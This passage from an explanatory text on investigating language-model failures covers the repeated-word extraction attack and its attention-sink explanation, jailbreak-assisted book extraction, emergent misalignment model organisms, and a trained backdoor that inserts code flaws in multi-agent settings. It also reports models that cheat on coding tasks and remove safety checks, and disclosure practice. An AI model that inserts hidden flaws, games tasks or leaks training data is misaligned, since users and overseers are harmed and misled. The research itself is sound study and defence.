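Here *d* is the length of the vectors. The layer then adds up the values of all these tokens, each multiplied by its weight. A layer contains several attention heads, which do this in parallel with different queries, keys and values.

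The weights always add up to 1, so a head has to put its attention somewhere even when no earlier token is relevant. Trained models tend to put the surplus on the first token, whose value then contributes little to the result. Researchers call this token an attention sink, and earlier work by Xiao and colleagues found that models need it to write fluently. Yona and colleagues traced how LLaMA-2 creates one:

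1. The first attention layer marks the opening token. Its heads prefer to attend to tokens other than the current one. But a model can only look backwards, and nothing comes before the opening token, so it has to attend to itself. The result looks different from that of any later token.
2. A few neurons in an early layer respond to this mark and make the opening token's internal state much larger. Yona and colleagues call them sink neurons and found two of them in LLaMA-2.
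3. Later layers give this enlarged state a large share of their attention.

A long repetition makes the first step fail. When the same word fills most of the text, nearly all the tokens a copy can attend to are identical to it, so the first layer produces nearly the same result as if the word stood alone at the start of a text. The layer therefore marks the copies as opening tokens, the sink neurons enlarge their states, and the later layers attend to them far too much. On this account, that disruption makes the model diverge.

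### The theorem about repeated tokens

Yona and colleagues also prove that the confusion becomes complete in the limit. Their proof compares a text *Sₙ*, which consists of *k* fixed tokens (such as an instruction) followed by *n* copies of a token *x*, with a text *S*\* that consists of *x* alone. As *n* grows without limit, the model's internal state for the last token of *Sₙ* approaches its state for *x* in *S*\*.

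The proof for one layer is short. The comparison between a query and a key can't be arbitrarily large, so no single token can keep a large share of the attention as the text grows. Its weight is at most *C*/*n* for some constant *C*. The *k* tokens of the instruction together get at most *kC*/*n*, and all the remaining attention goes to copies of *x*, which have the same value. If no value vector is longer than *r*, the attention results for the two texts satisfy:

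difference ≤ 2*rkC*/*n*

With ten times as many copies, this bound is ten times smaller. The proof extends to many layers because each layer can magnify a difference by only a limited factor.

The theorem requires a token's position to affect only the queries and keys, as it does in the LLaMA models. Some older designs add position information to the token's vector, so the copies would have different values and the theorem would not apply.

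The theorem concerns infinitely long repetition, so Yona and colleagues also measured the effect in finite text. In LLaMA-2, repeating a word 500 times after a short prefix brought the first attention layer's output close to its output for the word alone. The theorem doesn't prove that the model will then diverge, and the evidence for that step comes from experiments.

### Ablation and repair

Large internal states and strange outputs could occur together without one causing the other, so Yona and colleagues tested for a causal link using ablation, which means switching off a component to see what changes. They set the output of the sink neurons to zero and ran the model on 1,200 repeats of several tokens. The states of the repeated tokens and the opening token became much smaller. They found the same in LLaMA-1, LLaMA-3 and a Mistral model.

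This is good evidence that the same neurons enlarge both kinds of state. It is weaker evidence about the cause of the divergence, because it also removes the normal attention sink that the model needs for fluent text. If the output changed, the cause could be the loss of that sink or the loss of the other kind of enlarged state.

The repair is more selective. While the model reads the prompt, a small program records the sink neuron's activation at the second token, where there is normally no sink. It then copies that activation to every later token, including those the model generates. The first token remains a sink, but no other token can become one. Yona and colleagues show examples in which this prevents the divergence, but they don't measure how often it works. A stronger test would run the repair on many words and compare it with the same change to other neurons in the layer.

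They did measure side effects, using five standard benchmarks. The table shows how many points each score changed after the repair.

| Benchmark | LLaMA-1 7B | LLaMA-2 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | +0.12 | +0.97 | −0.83 |
| HellaSwag | −0.02 | +0.01 | −0.48 |
| TruthfulQA | −1.83 | +0.24 | −1.11 |
| WinoGrande | 0.00 | +0.08 | −0.48 |
| AI2-ARC | +0.26 | −0.18 | −0.51 |

Yona and colleagues call these changes negligible. That seems fair for the LLaMA models, apart from the drop on TruthfulQA, but all five Mistral scores fell, which may reflect a small but real loss in performance. The benchmarks mostly consist of short questions, so they wouldn't reveal a problem that appears only in long documents.

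The explanation also implied that some inputs without exact repetition would disturb the same neurons, and some did. A filter for repeated words therefore wouldn't remove the underlying weakness.

Some findings differed between the open-weight models. LLaMA-1 needed about 450 repeats to form a false sink, LLaMA-2 about 1,000, Mistral 1,200 and LLaMA-3 about 4,000. Only LLaMA-2's first layer showed a preference for other tokens, so the other models must detect the opening token in some other way. Even in LLaMA-2, some words never became sinks however often they appeared. The theorem applies to every word, so some other factor must determine whether the sink neurons respond.

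### Did ChatGPT diverge for the same reason?

The best evidence is that, in the original failure, ChatGPT diverged only when the repeated word was a single token. Nasr and colleagues measured this more closely on gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, because OpenAI's API returned token probabilities for that model but not for the chat model. After about 250 repeats of a one-token word, the probability of another repeat fell quickly from 90% to below 0.1%. For words of two or three tokens, it stayed above 99% after several thousand repeats.

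The attention-sink explanation fits this well. The proof requires the repeated tokens to be identical, and repeating a two-token word alternates between two different tokens. A simpler mechanism, such as a repetition penalty, would have stopped the repetition of multi-token words too. The number of repeats is also of a similar order of magnitude to the 450 it took with LLaMA-1.

But these facts were public before Yona and colleagues started, so they can't count as successful predictions. Their experiments were on open-weight models, so the last step of the loop is still missing: testing the new prediction about inputs without exact repetition on ChatGPT. Such a test would now be hard to interpret because OpenAI has patched the original attack. If a related input failed today, a tester couldn't tell whether the explanation was wrong or the patch had worked.

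Outsiders also can't check whether the theorem applies to ChatGPT, because OpenAI hasn't disclosed the architecture of GPT-3.5. The repeated-word attack did not work on GPT-4. This is compatible with the explanation, since the number of repeats needed differs between models (LLaMA-3 needed almost nine times as many as LLaMA-1), but nothing in the explanation implied that the attack would fail on GPT-4.

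The proof suggests a test that needs only black-box access. The bound grows with *k*, the number of tokens before the repetition, so a longer instruction should delay the breakdown. The instruction's length shouldn't matter if the breakdown depended only on how many times the model had repeated the word. The prediction is rough because the bound is only an upper limit on the difference, but a tester could have checked it on gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct in an afternoon.

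Attention sinks are a plausible cause of ChatGPT's divergence, and better supported than most explanations outsiders can offer for a closed model. They may not explain why the model leaked training data.

### Divergence without leakage, and leakage without divergence

In a 2025 paper, Nasr and colleagues tested the repeated-word attack on 12 open models. All of them diverged, some much more often than others, but they almost never produced training data afterwards. Two Pythia models produced it in less than 0.05% of cases and LLaMA 65B in less than 0.14%. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro diverged in 44% of 3,750 attempts, but only 0.35% of the tokens in those replies were memorised, and these came from 23 documents.

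The open models could leak plenty of memorised text. When the researchers prompted LLaMA 65B with random snippets, 0.79% of the tokens it generated belonged to memorised passages. Repeated-word prompts disrupted the model's normal behaviour but did not make it output the memorised text.

Memorised text can also come out without repetition. In the same paper, the researchers fine-tuned gpt-3.5-turbo on 1,000 examples of completing a text, so that it stopped behaving like a chatbot. They then prompted it with random snippets and excluded anything that was in the examples. The table gives the share of tokens in memorised passages.

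| Model | Before fine-tuning | Fine-tuned on public text | Fine-tuned on passages ChatGPT had leaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.08% | 4.27% | 16.87% |
| GPT-4 | 0.60% | 4.8% | 11.35% |
| LLaMA-2-Chat 70B | 0.0% | 0.12% | 1.44% |

The GPT-4 row shows that the model had memorised a lot of text, even though the repeated-word attack had failed on it. The fine-tuned GPT-3.5 models could also continue more than 75% of the leaked passages that the researchers had held back from fine-tuning. LLaMA-2 70B without chat training produced memorised text at a rate of 4.11%, so chat training seems to have hidden much of what the model had memorised, and fine-tuning brought only part of it back.

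These results suggest that long repetition makes many models diverge, possibly through attention sinks, and that what a model writes after diverging depends on other things, including how much it has memorised. Nasr and colleagues speculated in 2023 that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on the same data several times, which is known to increase memorisation. That could explain why ChatGPT had memorised so much, but not why repetition made it output training data and had hardly any such effect on LLaMA.

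Yona and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how attention sinks lead to leakage. They give one example that they could check against public training data. Given a short word repeated 50 times, a Pythia model wrote a few sentences about 3D printing that resemble a web page in its training data. The sentences only paraphrase the page, so they wouldn't pass the 50-token test, and a model could write them from general knowledge of 3D printing.

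A provider that applied the repair might prevent the divergence, but the memorised text would still be in the weights, and a user might extract it another way.

### Extraction from later models

*Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) recovered training data without making a model diverge. It looked for post-training examples rather than web text. The researchers generated many outputs and searched the post-training data for the closest match in meaning to each one, which catches near-copies that an exact search would miss. Many of the outputs were identical or very close to training examples. The method only works on models whose developers publish their post-training data, which again limits the test to open models.

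Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening of a book and asked it to continue, then kept asking for more. This is close to a test for discoverable memorisation. They had the books, so they could verify the results without the companies' training data.

They measured the share of a book that a model reproduced in long, nearly verbatim stretches. The table shows their results for the first Harry Potter novel, from one run per model.

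| Model | Share of the book recovered | Jailbreak needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes, after 258 attempts |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes, after 5,179 attempts |

Ahmed and colleagues used an open-weight model to help choose books. They mostly tried ones that earlier work had shown Llama 3.1 70B had memorised almost entirely. This was a useful but unreliable guide. They attempted eleven books still in copyright, and most of their experiments recovered no more than 10% of the text.

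They used different settings for each model and warn against ranking the models by these results. The 4.0% for GPT-4.1 is particularly easy to misread, because the model refused to continue after the first chapter. The figure shows where it stopped, not how much of the book it had memorised. The 0.02% that Nasr and colleagues first measured for ChatGPT was misleading for much the same reason.

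## Recreating a failure by training an open-weight model

The open-weight models in the last case broke down over repeated words without any extra training. When a failure never appears in the stand-in, or appears too rarely to study, researchers may train the stand-in until it shows that failure. They call the resulting model a model organism, after the flies and mice that biologists breed for experiments.

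Suppose a team suspects that false memories in the training data cause the seahorse failure. It could test the idea in four steps.

1. Fine-tune an open-weight model on invented posts by people who remember some other emoji that doesn't exist.
2. Train a matched control, a second copy of the model that gets the same training except for the suspected cause. Here, the people in the posts would correctly deny that the emoji exists.
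3. Ask both models about missing emojis that none of the posts mention. Questions about the emoji in the posts would only test the models' memory.
4. Compare the activations of the two models, and check whether altering them starts or stops the failure.

If only the first model prints strings of wrong emojis, false memories can cause the failure. But they may not contribute to the failure in ChatGPT, which OpenAI trained on different data.

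### Emergent misalignment in GPT-4o

The best-known model organisms show emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model give harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they used OpenAI's API to fine-tune GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests with answers that contained security flaws. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes in conversations that had nothing to do with code. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026), Betley and colleagues reported misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on 48 preregistered questions.

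The lower figure is the better guide to how far the effect spreads. According to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026), Betley and colleagues picked the eight questions afterwards because those questions had produced interesting behaviour.

Two controls help explain the result. GPT-4o didn't become misaligned when the researchers trained it on secure code, so training on code isn't the cause. The misalignment also largely disappeared when they kept the flawed code but presented it as material for a security course, so the flaws alone don't explain it. The model seems to respond to what the answers imply about the intentions behind them.

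Most later studies use the same scoring. A judge model rates each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and an answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The coherence rule keeps gibberish out of the count. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) rescored one set of answers with different judges and slightly different rules, such as whether a score exactly on the threshold counts. The misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%.

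They also fine-tuned a small Llama model on odd but harmless material. Of its coherent answers, 5.88% counted as misaligned after training on unpopular tastes in art and music, and 4.52% after training on toilet humour. A rate of a few per cent is therefore hard to interpret without a matched control.

### Reproductions on open-weight models

Insecure code has a much weaker effect on most open-weight models. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 of them, with 4 to 671 billion parameters, on either secure or insecure code, and repeated each experiment with a second random seed. They then had each model complete 240 unfinished sentences three times, and a judge scored the completions from 0 to 10.

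Training GPT-4o on insecure code lowered its average score by 2.38 points more than training it on secure code did, which confirms the original finding. Among the open-weight models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B showed a significant difference with both seeds, while three others showed one with a single seed. A red team that used a small open-weight model in place of GPT-4o would probably have found nothing, and might have concluded that the failure was specific to GPT-4o.

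The amount of training also matters. The models that became misaligned had learned, on average, 93% of the coding task before the misalignment became significant. A team that stopped training as soon as the model could write insecure code might miss the effect.

Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) wanted a model that was often misaligned but still coherent, so they replaced the code in the training data with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless tips on extreme sports. In the OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) report that some of these models gave misaligned answers 40% of the time while 99% of their answers were coherent. Those models had as few as 14 billion parameters. Turner and colleagues also experimented with models of only 0.5 billion parameters and with training that changed a single weight matrix.

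Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, used the same three datasets to train three copies of a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, one on each dataset. They asked each copy 168 questions from other fields, repeating each question eight times. The misalignment rate was 26.8% after medical advice, 34.5% after financial advice and 27.3% after sports tips. A control trained on good medical advice gave no misaligned answers in 112 attempts, although it was asked different questions.

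Advice may work better than code partly because of its format. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) rewrote advice as code and code as advice while keeping the content. Models trained on the code versions had misalignment rates 52.5% lower on average. The subject also matters. Reckless medical advice made all 12 models score worse in Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments, but they point out that it is already close to test questions about harm. Some of the high rates may therefore reflect what the models were directly trained to do rather than its spread to unrelated topics.

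Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tried to remove this overlap. They trained eight open-weight models on 13 datasets and left out test items from the same field as the training data. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained a control on the same prompts with good answers. They tested for eight kinds of bad behaviour and measured each change as a share of the room left for the model to get worse:

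shift = (rate after training − rate before training) / (1 − rate before training)

A model whose rate rises from 50% to 75% has a shift of 0.5. The average shift ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, and was close to zero for the controls. After training on insecure code, the eight models together scored 0.00 on the eight original questions, but they gave more discriminatory answers on other tests.

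Domingues and colleagues found no clear link between a model's size and its shift, whereas Schreiber and Goldstein found that larger models were more affected. The results may be compatible, because Domingues and colleagues tested models only up to 70 billion parameters, and Schreiber and Goldstein saw a consistent effect only above 200 billion. The two newest models barely changed, but this doesn't prove that newer models resist the effect, because fine-tuning reached the attention parts of only 16 of the 64 layers in Qwen3.8-27B. Ministral changed much more, but it also lost nearly 7 points on ability tests, so some of its bad answers may be mistakes. Each combination of model and dataset also had only one training run.

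Nadaf could not reproduce the contrast between insecure code and the security course. In a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, training on insecure code led to misaligned answers in 1.8% to 5.2% of cases, and training on the course version did so in 4.5% to 8.0%. The course version was the control that made the GPT-4o result striking, but in this model it produced slightly more misaligned answers than the insecure code. Teams that train on advice instead of code get a stronger effect, but they no longer test the same contrast.

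### A direction that drives the misalignment

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause inside models like those of Turner and colleagues. They compared the activations *h* for misaligned and aligned answers and computed the difference:

*v* = average *h* for misaligned answers − average *h* for aligned answers

Adding a multiple of *v* to the activations of an aligned model, which researchers call steering, made it misaligned. They also ablated *v*, removing the part of each activation that points in its direction. If *v* has length 1, this means replacing *h* with:

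*h* − (*h*·*v*)*v*

Wang and colleagues report that this made many different misaligned models better aligned. A direction found in one model also worked in others, so the models seemed to share a mechanism.

Haseeb and Tahir traced such directions to particular attention heads. They ranked 368 heads in each of their three models by how strongly each pushed the activations towards misalignment, and three heads were in the top five in all three models. They then replaced the outputs of each model's top five heads with those of the original Qwen model. The table shows the misalignment rates, with random heads from the same layers as a control.

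| Training data | No replacement | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports tips | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The top heads matter, but more than half of the misalignment remained in the medical model. The test used only nine questions, so the exact rates are uncertain.

Nadaf looked for the mechanism in a model before any harmful training. The model processed the same answers twice, once with a system prompt that described the speaker as reckless and once with one that described the speaker as cautious. Because the answers were identical, the directions in which the activations differed reflected who was supposed to be speaking. When Nadaf removed these directions from the activations throughout training on harmful data, the misalignment rate fell from 27.7% to 0.0%.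 Removing random directions had no effect. When Nadaf added the directions to the model without harmful training, up to 45.4% of its answers were misaligned.

This is strong evidence that the directions matter, but removing them also stopped the model from learning the bad behaviour in its training data. The experiment therefore doesn't isolate what makes the behaviour spread to other topics.

Li and colleagues found that the shared direction does not extend to all kinds of training data. They measured the cosine similarity between directions from different models, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. It averaged 0.77 between two copies of an OLMo model, one trained on medical advice and the other on financial advice. Between medical advice and insecure code, it was −0.04. Ablating the medical model's own direction reduced its misalignment rate from 4.48% to 1.30%, while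 ablating the insecure-code direction instead raised the rate to 15.28%. An explanation that fits models trained on advice may therefore fail for models trained on insecure code, where the effect was first found.

### OpenAI's analysis of GPT-4o

Only OpenAI can look for *v* in GPT-4o. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI began by reproducing the failure with insecure code and with wrong advice in eight fields, such as health, law and car maintenance. For each field, they had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. They trained three copies of the model on each set and tested them on 44 prompts, using a stricter judge than Betley and colleagues had used. Training on wrong answers produced misalignment, but training on correct ones didn't. Here too, wrong advice had a stronger effect than insecure code.

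To look inside GPT-4o, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks each activation down into a few features from a dictionary of 2.1 million. Each feature is a direction in the activations. They selected 1,000 features that had become more active after the harmful training, steered GPT-4o with each one, and kept the ten with the strongest effect on misalignment.

They named the strongest one the "toxic persona" feature. In ordinary text, it is most active in speech by morally questionable characters. It also responds to jailbreaks that ask the model to play a role. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned copies. The researchers kept incoherent answers to at most 10%. Several other features respond to sarcasm.

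Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns to imitate many characters in pre-training, including malicious ones. Bad advice is more likely to come from a malicious character, so training on it strengthens that character and brings out its other habits. This would explain why training a model on bad advice about cars can lead it to suggest crimes.

### Comparing the explanations

The studies agree that a few directions can start and stop the misalignment. Wang and colleagues describe the work of Turner, Soligo and their colleagues as concurrent, so neither group is likely to have fitted its explanation to the other's findings. The agreement is therefore more convincing than if outsiders had started from OpenAI's answer.

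It is much less certain that Soligo and colleagues' *v* corresponds to the toxic persona feature. The two vectors come from different models and were found by different methods. Subtracting two averages gives a single direction that can mix malice with style or topic, whereas a sparse autoencoder separates many features, which researchers then name by reading the texts that activate them. So *v* could be a blend of several of OpenAI's features.

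Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) offer a closer comparison in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* because they also used sparse autoencoders, on four open-weight models. Harmful training again strengthened features related to jailbreak personas and sarcasm, and steering with single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. The researchers also searched an open pre-training corpus for the source of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. This supports OpenAI's account, at least for models trained on similar text.

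Li and colleagues found that the models behaved worse on questions whose activations were close to those of the training data. They therefore dispute that the model turns into an evil character, which they argue should behave badly whatever the question. The average correlation between distance from the training data and harmfulness was −0.75, compared with −0.08 for models given a system prompt with instructions to be evil. They averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 questions, so the correlation is probably weaker for single questions.

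Their objection is strong against a complete change of character but weaker against the idea that training strengthens several features, which could be more active on some questions than on others. OpenAI's own results fit this second idea. Different datasets activated different mixtures of features, and the mixture for insecure code differed most from the rest, much as Li and colleagues found with their directions. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) suggests another possibility, that harmful training damages the model's ability to keep characters distinct. It proposes training a model on harmful data while preserving that ability, to see whether the misalignment still appears.

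Some of the original findings now look less certain. Wang and colleagues reported that 35 training steps on secure code almost completely removed GPT-4o's misalignment. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, saw a similarly quick recovery in a Qwen model, but their safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they made the lengths similar, the quick recovery largely disappeared. They didn't test whether length also mattered for GPT-4o. They also found that a sudden turn in the weight changes, which Turner and colleagues had linked to the start of misalignment, did not reliably accompany changes in behaviour.

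The OpenAI study was also easier than a typical product investigation because it had three advantages that a red team lacks when it finds an unexplained failure in ChatGPT. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they already knew which failure to look for, that a judge could detect it without much sampling, and that they compared models before and after a short period of training.

### Models trained to insert flaws in a multi-agent setting

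Researchers can also build a model organism for a failure that nobody has reported in a product. Wang and Mannby (2026) were concerned that a model might write safe code for a person but flawed code when it infers that it is working with other AI agents. Ordinary single-agent tests would miss this. In *Topology-Conditioned Backdoors*, they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to behave this way, then tested it on 18 coding tasks outside its training data, with six attempts per task in each condition. The conditions differed only in how the setting was described to the model.

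| Setting in the prompt | Human review promised? | Attempts with flawed code |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | Yes | 0% |
| One agent | No | 0% |
| One agent, with multi-agent vocabulary | Yes | 0% |
| Several agents | Yes | 97% |
| Several agents | No | About 100% |

The placebo row, which uses multi-agent vocabulary, shows that the words alone don't trigger the failure. The human-review rows rule out the explanation that the model misbehaves only when nobody will check its work. The original Qwen model wrote almost no flawed code in any setting, so the behaviour came from the training. An independent security scanner found flaws in about 67% of the multi-agent attempts and in none of the attempts in other settings. If each of the 18 tasks counts once, the 95% upper bound on the flaw rate in each of those other settings is about 15%.

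Wang and Mannby also tested whether an AI auditor could find the hidden behaviour. They gave it 36 unlabelled outputs from a mixture of settings and repeated this ten times. In all ten runs the auditor concluded that there was a hidden policy, but it also did so in nine of ten runs with the original Qwen model, so its yes-or-no verdict barely distinguished the two models. When it had to name the trigger, it correctly named the multi-agent setting in nine runs, and it never named that trigger for the original model.

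The researchers conclude that auditors should compare a model's results on the same tasks in matched single-agent and multi-agent settings. They could measure the auditor's false alarms because they knew which model had the hidden behaviour, which is a major advantage of model organisms. But their organism was an easy case because its failure rate jumped from zero to nearly 100%. A product whose rate rose from 3% to 6% would be much harder to catch. The clean model was the original Qwen rather than a copy trained on the same tasks with sound code, so the audit also doesn't show how often harmless training would mislead the auditor.

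### Possible and actual failures

Wang and Mannby say they demonstrate "trainability, not natural emergence". Their experiment shows that a language model can have this failure, but not that any deployed model has it or that ordinary training would ever produce it.

The same distinction is easy to miss with emergent misalignment because the first model organism was a version of GPT-4o. Betley and colleagues produced the failure by fine-tuning their own copy, so the GPT-4o that ChatGPT users were talking to had not had that training.

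More realistic training can show whether a failure is likely to arise by accident. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o on human-written code and answers, including some with natural errors. After they excluded versions that had become too incoherent, the misalignment rate was below 1%. They also tested models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks, which scored 0% on the main misalignment test but were more deceptive about tools they couldn't use and more willing to remove safety checks. Developers may reward cheating by accident, so it is a more plausible cause of an actual failure than training on 6,000 deliberately flawed answers.

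OpenAI found one failure that nobody had set out to create, in a version of GPT-4o without safety training that it used only for internal evaluations. This model already gave misaligned answers 7% of the time, and about half of these recommended suicide to users who had asked about everyday problems. OpenAI thinks this was probably an unintended effect of training the model to answer every request.

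To test whether a product has the multi-agent failure, a red team could give it the same coding tasks under two descriptions of the setting and compare the number of flaws. A clear difference would show that the product has the failure, whatever the cause. If there were no clear difference, the team could rule out only large differences, and only for the settings it described. Wang and Mannby also only described other agents in their model's prompt, and they leave open whether working with real agents would trigger the same behaviour.

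## Reporting a failure and getting closer to the real model

The loop ends with a retest of the product. If the explanation holds up, the team has to tell the provider, and someone has to check that the fix works.

### Predicting before retesting

Before the retest, the team writes down what it expects. To test whether the chatbot generalises from other sea creatures or repeats false memories, it could prepare 100 questions about sea-animal emojis that don't exist and that nobody claims to remember, and 100 about sea animals that do have an emoji. It would also fix the judge's rule and decide that a gap of at least 10 percentage points supports generalisation and a smaller gap counts against it.

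Without a written prediction, a team can nearly always find some pattern that seems to fit. If it compares failure rates across 20 unrelated prompt features, such as length or language, with a 5% risk of a false alarm for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. The team can publish a checksum of the prediction file before the test and the file itself afterwards, so others can confirm that the prediction came first.

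### What to send the provider, and when

In computer security, researchers usually report a flaw privately and publish it after a fixed period, which gives the provider time to fix it and a reason not to delay. Nasr and colleagues did this with the repeated-word flaw, which they discovered on 11 July 2023. They reported it to OpenAI on 30 August and gave the company 90 days, until 28 November, before publishing.

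A useful report contains more than the prompt that worked:

- the claim or policy that the behaviour contradicts, and who could be harmed
- the written definition of the failure, and the failure rate with its confidence interval
- the full log, including attempts that didn't fail
- the shortened input and the original conversation
- the results from the stand-in, labelled as a hypothesis about the product, with the stand-in's exact configuration
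- the prediction made in advance and how it turned out
- the planned publication date

The team should leave some of the prompts that triggered the failure out of its report, so that it can later test the fix on prompts the provider hasn't seen. If the failure also affects the open-weight stand-in, the team should report it to that model's developer too.

### What the judges accepted at DEF CON

A contest at DEF CON, a hacking convention, shows how hard it is to get such reports. In August 2024, 495 participants looked for flaws in OLMo, Ai2's open language model, and WildGuard, a model that filters harmful requests and replies. They filed 200 reports and won $7,400 of the $10,000 in prize money (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, *To Err is AI*, 2024).

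To count as a flaw, a behaviour had to fall outside the intent and scope of the model's design, which the developer had described in a model card. CSET, one of whose researchers took part, gives the example of a claim that the model refuses at least 95% of toxic questions about members of minority groups. One toxic reply doesn't contradict that claim. But a model that refuses exactly 95% of such questions would answer four or more out of 20 less than 2% of the time. Four answers out of 20 would be good evidence against the claim, as long as the participant hadn't picked the questions because they had already got answers. The contest software logged every prompt and reply, so participants couldn't hide attempts that hadn't made the model fail.

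The judges checked whether a flaw was significant, whether the evidence supported it and whether it contradicted the documentation. They returned most reports at the first check, and the most common reason was that a report gave a single example of a known kind of failure. On the first day they added a $50 prize for interesting single prompts, alongside $500 for systematic flaws. Participants then submitted so many single jailbreaks that the judges stopped paying $50 for them that evening. One security engineer who had relied on such jailbreaks went on to demonstrate systematic failures and earned $2,350 in all. McGregor and colleagues think he would have given up without the small prizes.

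The CSET researcher won the prize for the best single submission by asking OLMo for help with laws that don't exist. The model readily summarised an invented Nevada bill. The judges asked for 20 different prompts instead of the original eight, so the researcher wrote 12 more. The organisers then added a warning to the model card that the model may give professional advice and can't replace a qualified professional. The prompts showed that the model was unsuitable for a whole type of use, which is more helpful to a developer than another jailbreak. Since all 20 were variations on one idea, they don't measure how often ordinary users would get false legal advice.

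While reading the reports, the judges discovered that when WildGuard detected a problem, the system asked OLMo again with an added instruction to refuse, instead of inserting a fixed refusal. Participants couldn't see this step, which made jailbreaks easier. Anyone could download both models, but a copy with a fixed refusal would have been harder to jailbreak than the system in the contest.

Testers elsewhere have no judges to talk to and may have no permission to test. McGregor and colleagues write that the lack of protection for researchers has held back evaluations. They ask for a safe harbor, a rule that shields good-faith testers from punishment, and want it to apply even at companies without a reporting programme. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues were still recommending safe harbors for testers who follow established good practice. They also want these protections to leave no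 gap in liability.

McGregor and colleagues call it an open question what testers should disclose, how soon, and which flaws a developer has to fix. Public disclosure of a flaw warns users and companies that build on the model, but it also helps attackers exploit the flaw until the developer fixes it.

### Testing the repair

A provider can block the reported prompts without repairing the flaw. To check the repair, a team needs to test the reported prompts, new prompts of the same kind, and harmless prompts that look similar. For the repeated-word flaw, the new prompts would include inputs that disturbed open-weight models without exact repetition. If the new prompts still work after the reported ones stop working, the flaw is probably still there. A harmless prompt might ask for a word five times, to check that the repair doesn't interfere with ordinary requests.

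The rarer the failure was, the more new prompts the test needs. If the product failed on less than 3% of such prompts before, 100 new prompts without a failure are weak evidence of a repair, by the rule of three.

Sometimes the people who found a flaw can't test the repair. AISI, for example, found a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 but couldn't test the fix. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), OpenAI said its own external red-teaming had confirmed that the final configuration blocked all verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks. That is some reassurance, but it covers only jailbreaks that testers had already verified, and AISI could have looked for new ones.

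### The dispute over black-box audits

Testers use stand-ins partly because they lack access to the target model's internals. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors should have that access, and lists five limits of audits that rely on inputs and outputs. Cathy O'Neil, who audits algorithms professionally, answered each of the five in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a post on her blog, mathbabe.

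| Limit, according to Casper and colleagues | O'Neil's reply |
|---|---|
| Auditors can try only a few of the possible inputs, so they miss unusual failures | She uses all the available records of how a system treated real people |
| Auditors can't study the system's components separately | An audit should establish whether something is wrong, not where |
| Results can mislead, for instance when a biased system passes tests for discrimination | The reasoning doesn't matter if the system consistently passes a good set of tests |
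| Explanations of single decisions are unreliable | True, but such explanations are almost always nonsense, so auditors should test for harm |
| Results give little help with repairs | True, but an auditor who also did repairs would have a conflict of interest |

Much of the disagreement is about what an audit is for. O'Neil accepts that black-box tests don't locate faults or guide repairs, but she considers both tasks the job of engineers.

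She is right about questions of outcome. To find out whether a hospital's software treats Black patients worse than others, an auditor needs records of what happened to patients far more than the software's weights. She gets those records from companies, sometimes because a regulator requires it, so her audits use something close to what Casper and colleagues call outside-the-box access, meaning information about how a company developed and deployed a system. Someone with an ordinary chatbot account doesn't have these records.

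Casper and colleagues are right about rare failures, deliberate attacks and causes. Past conversations don't include jailbreaks that people haven't invented yet, and no finite number of queries can prove that a model has no failing input. A model's consistent passes on tests are also less reassuring if its developer knows the tests, because the developer can train the model to pass them without removing the flaw.

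Internal access can also provide evidence that a failure is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a model adapts its answers to a user's politics. An auditor with black-box access can only collect answers that look unbiased, but one with white-box access can train classifiers on the model's activations to detect whether the user claimed to be conservative or liberal. If these classifiers fail, the model has probably not kept the information it would need to flatter the user. This is not proof, because a better classifier might succeed.

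*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) takes a middle position and treats black-box access as the minimum for any audit, mainly because outputs are direct evidence of how the system behaves, whatever its inner workings. Outputs provide that evidence only if auditors get the same version and settings as users. The same condition applies to access to a model's internals, since a provider could give auditors the weights of a model it no longer runs.

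### Three levels of access

In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed three access levels that cover the model, information about it and the time for testing. Each level includes everything in the one before.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | What a tester could do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
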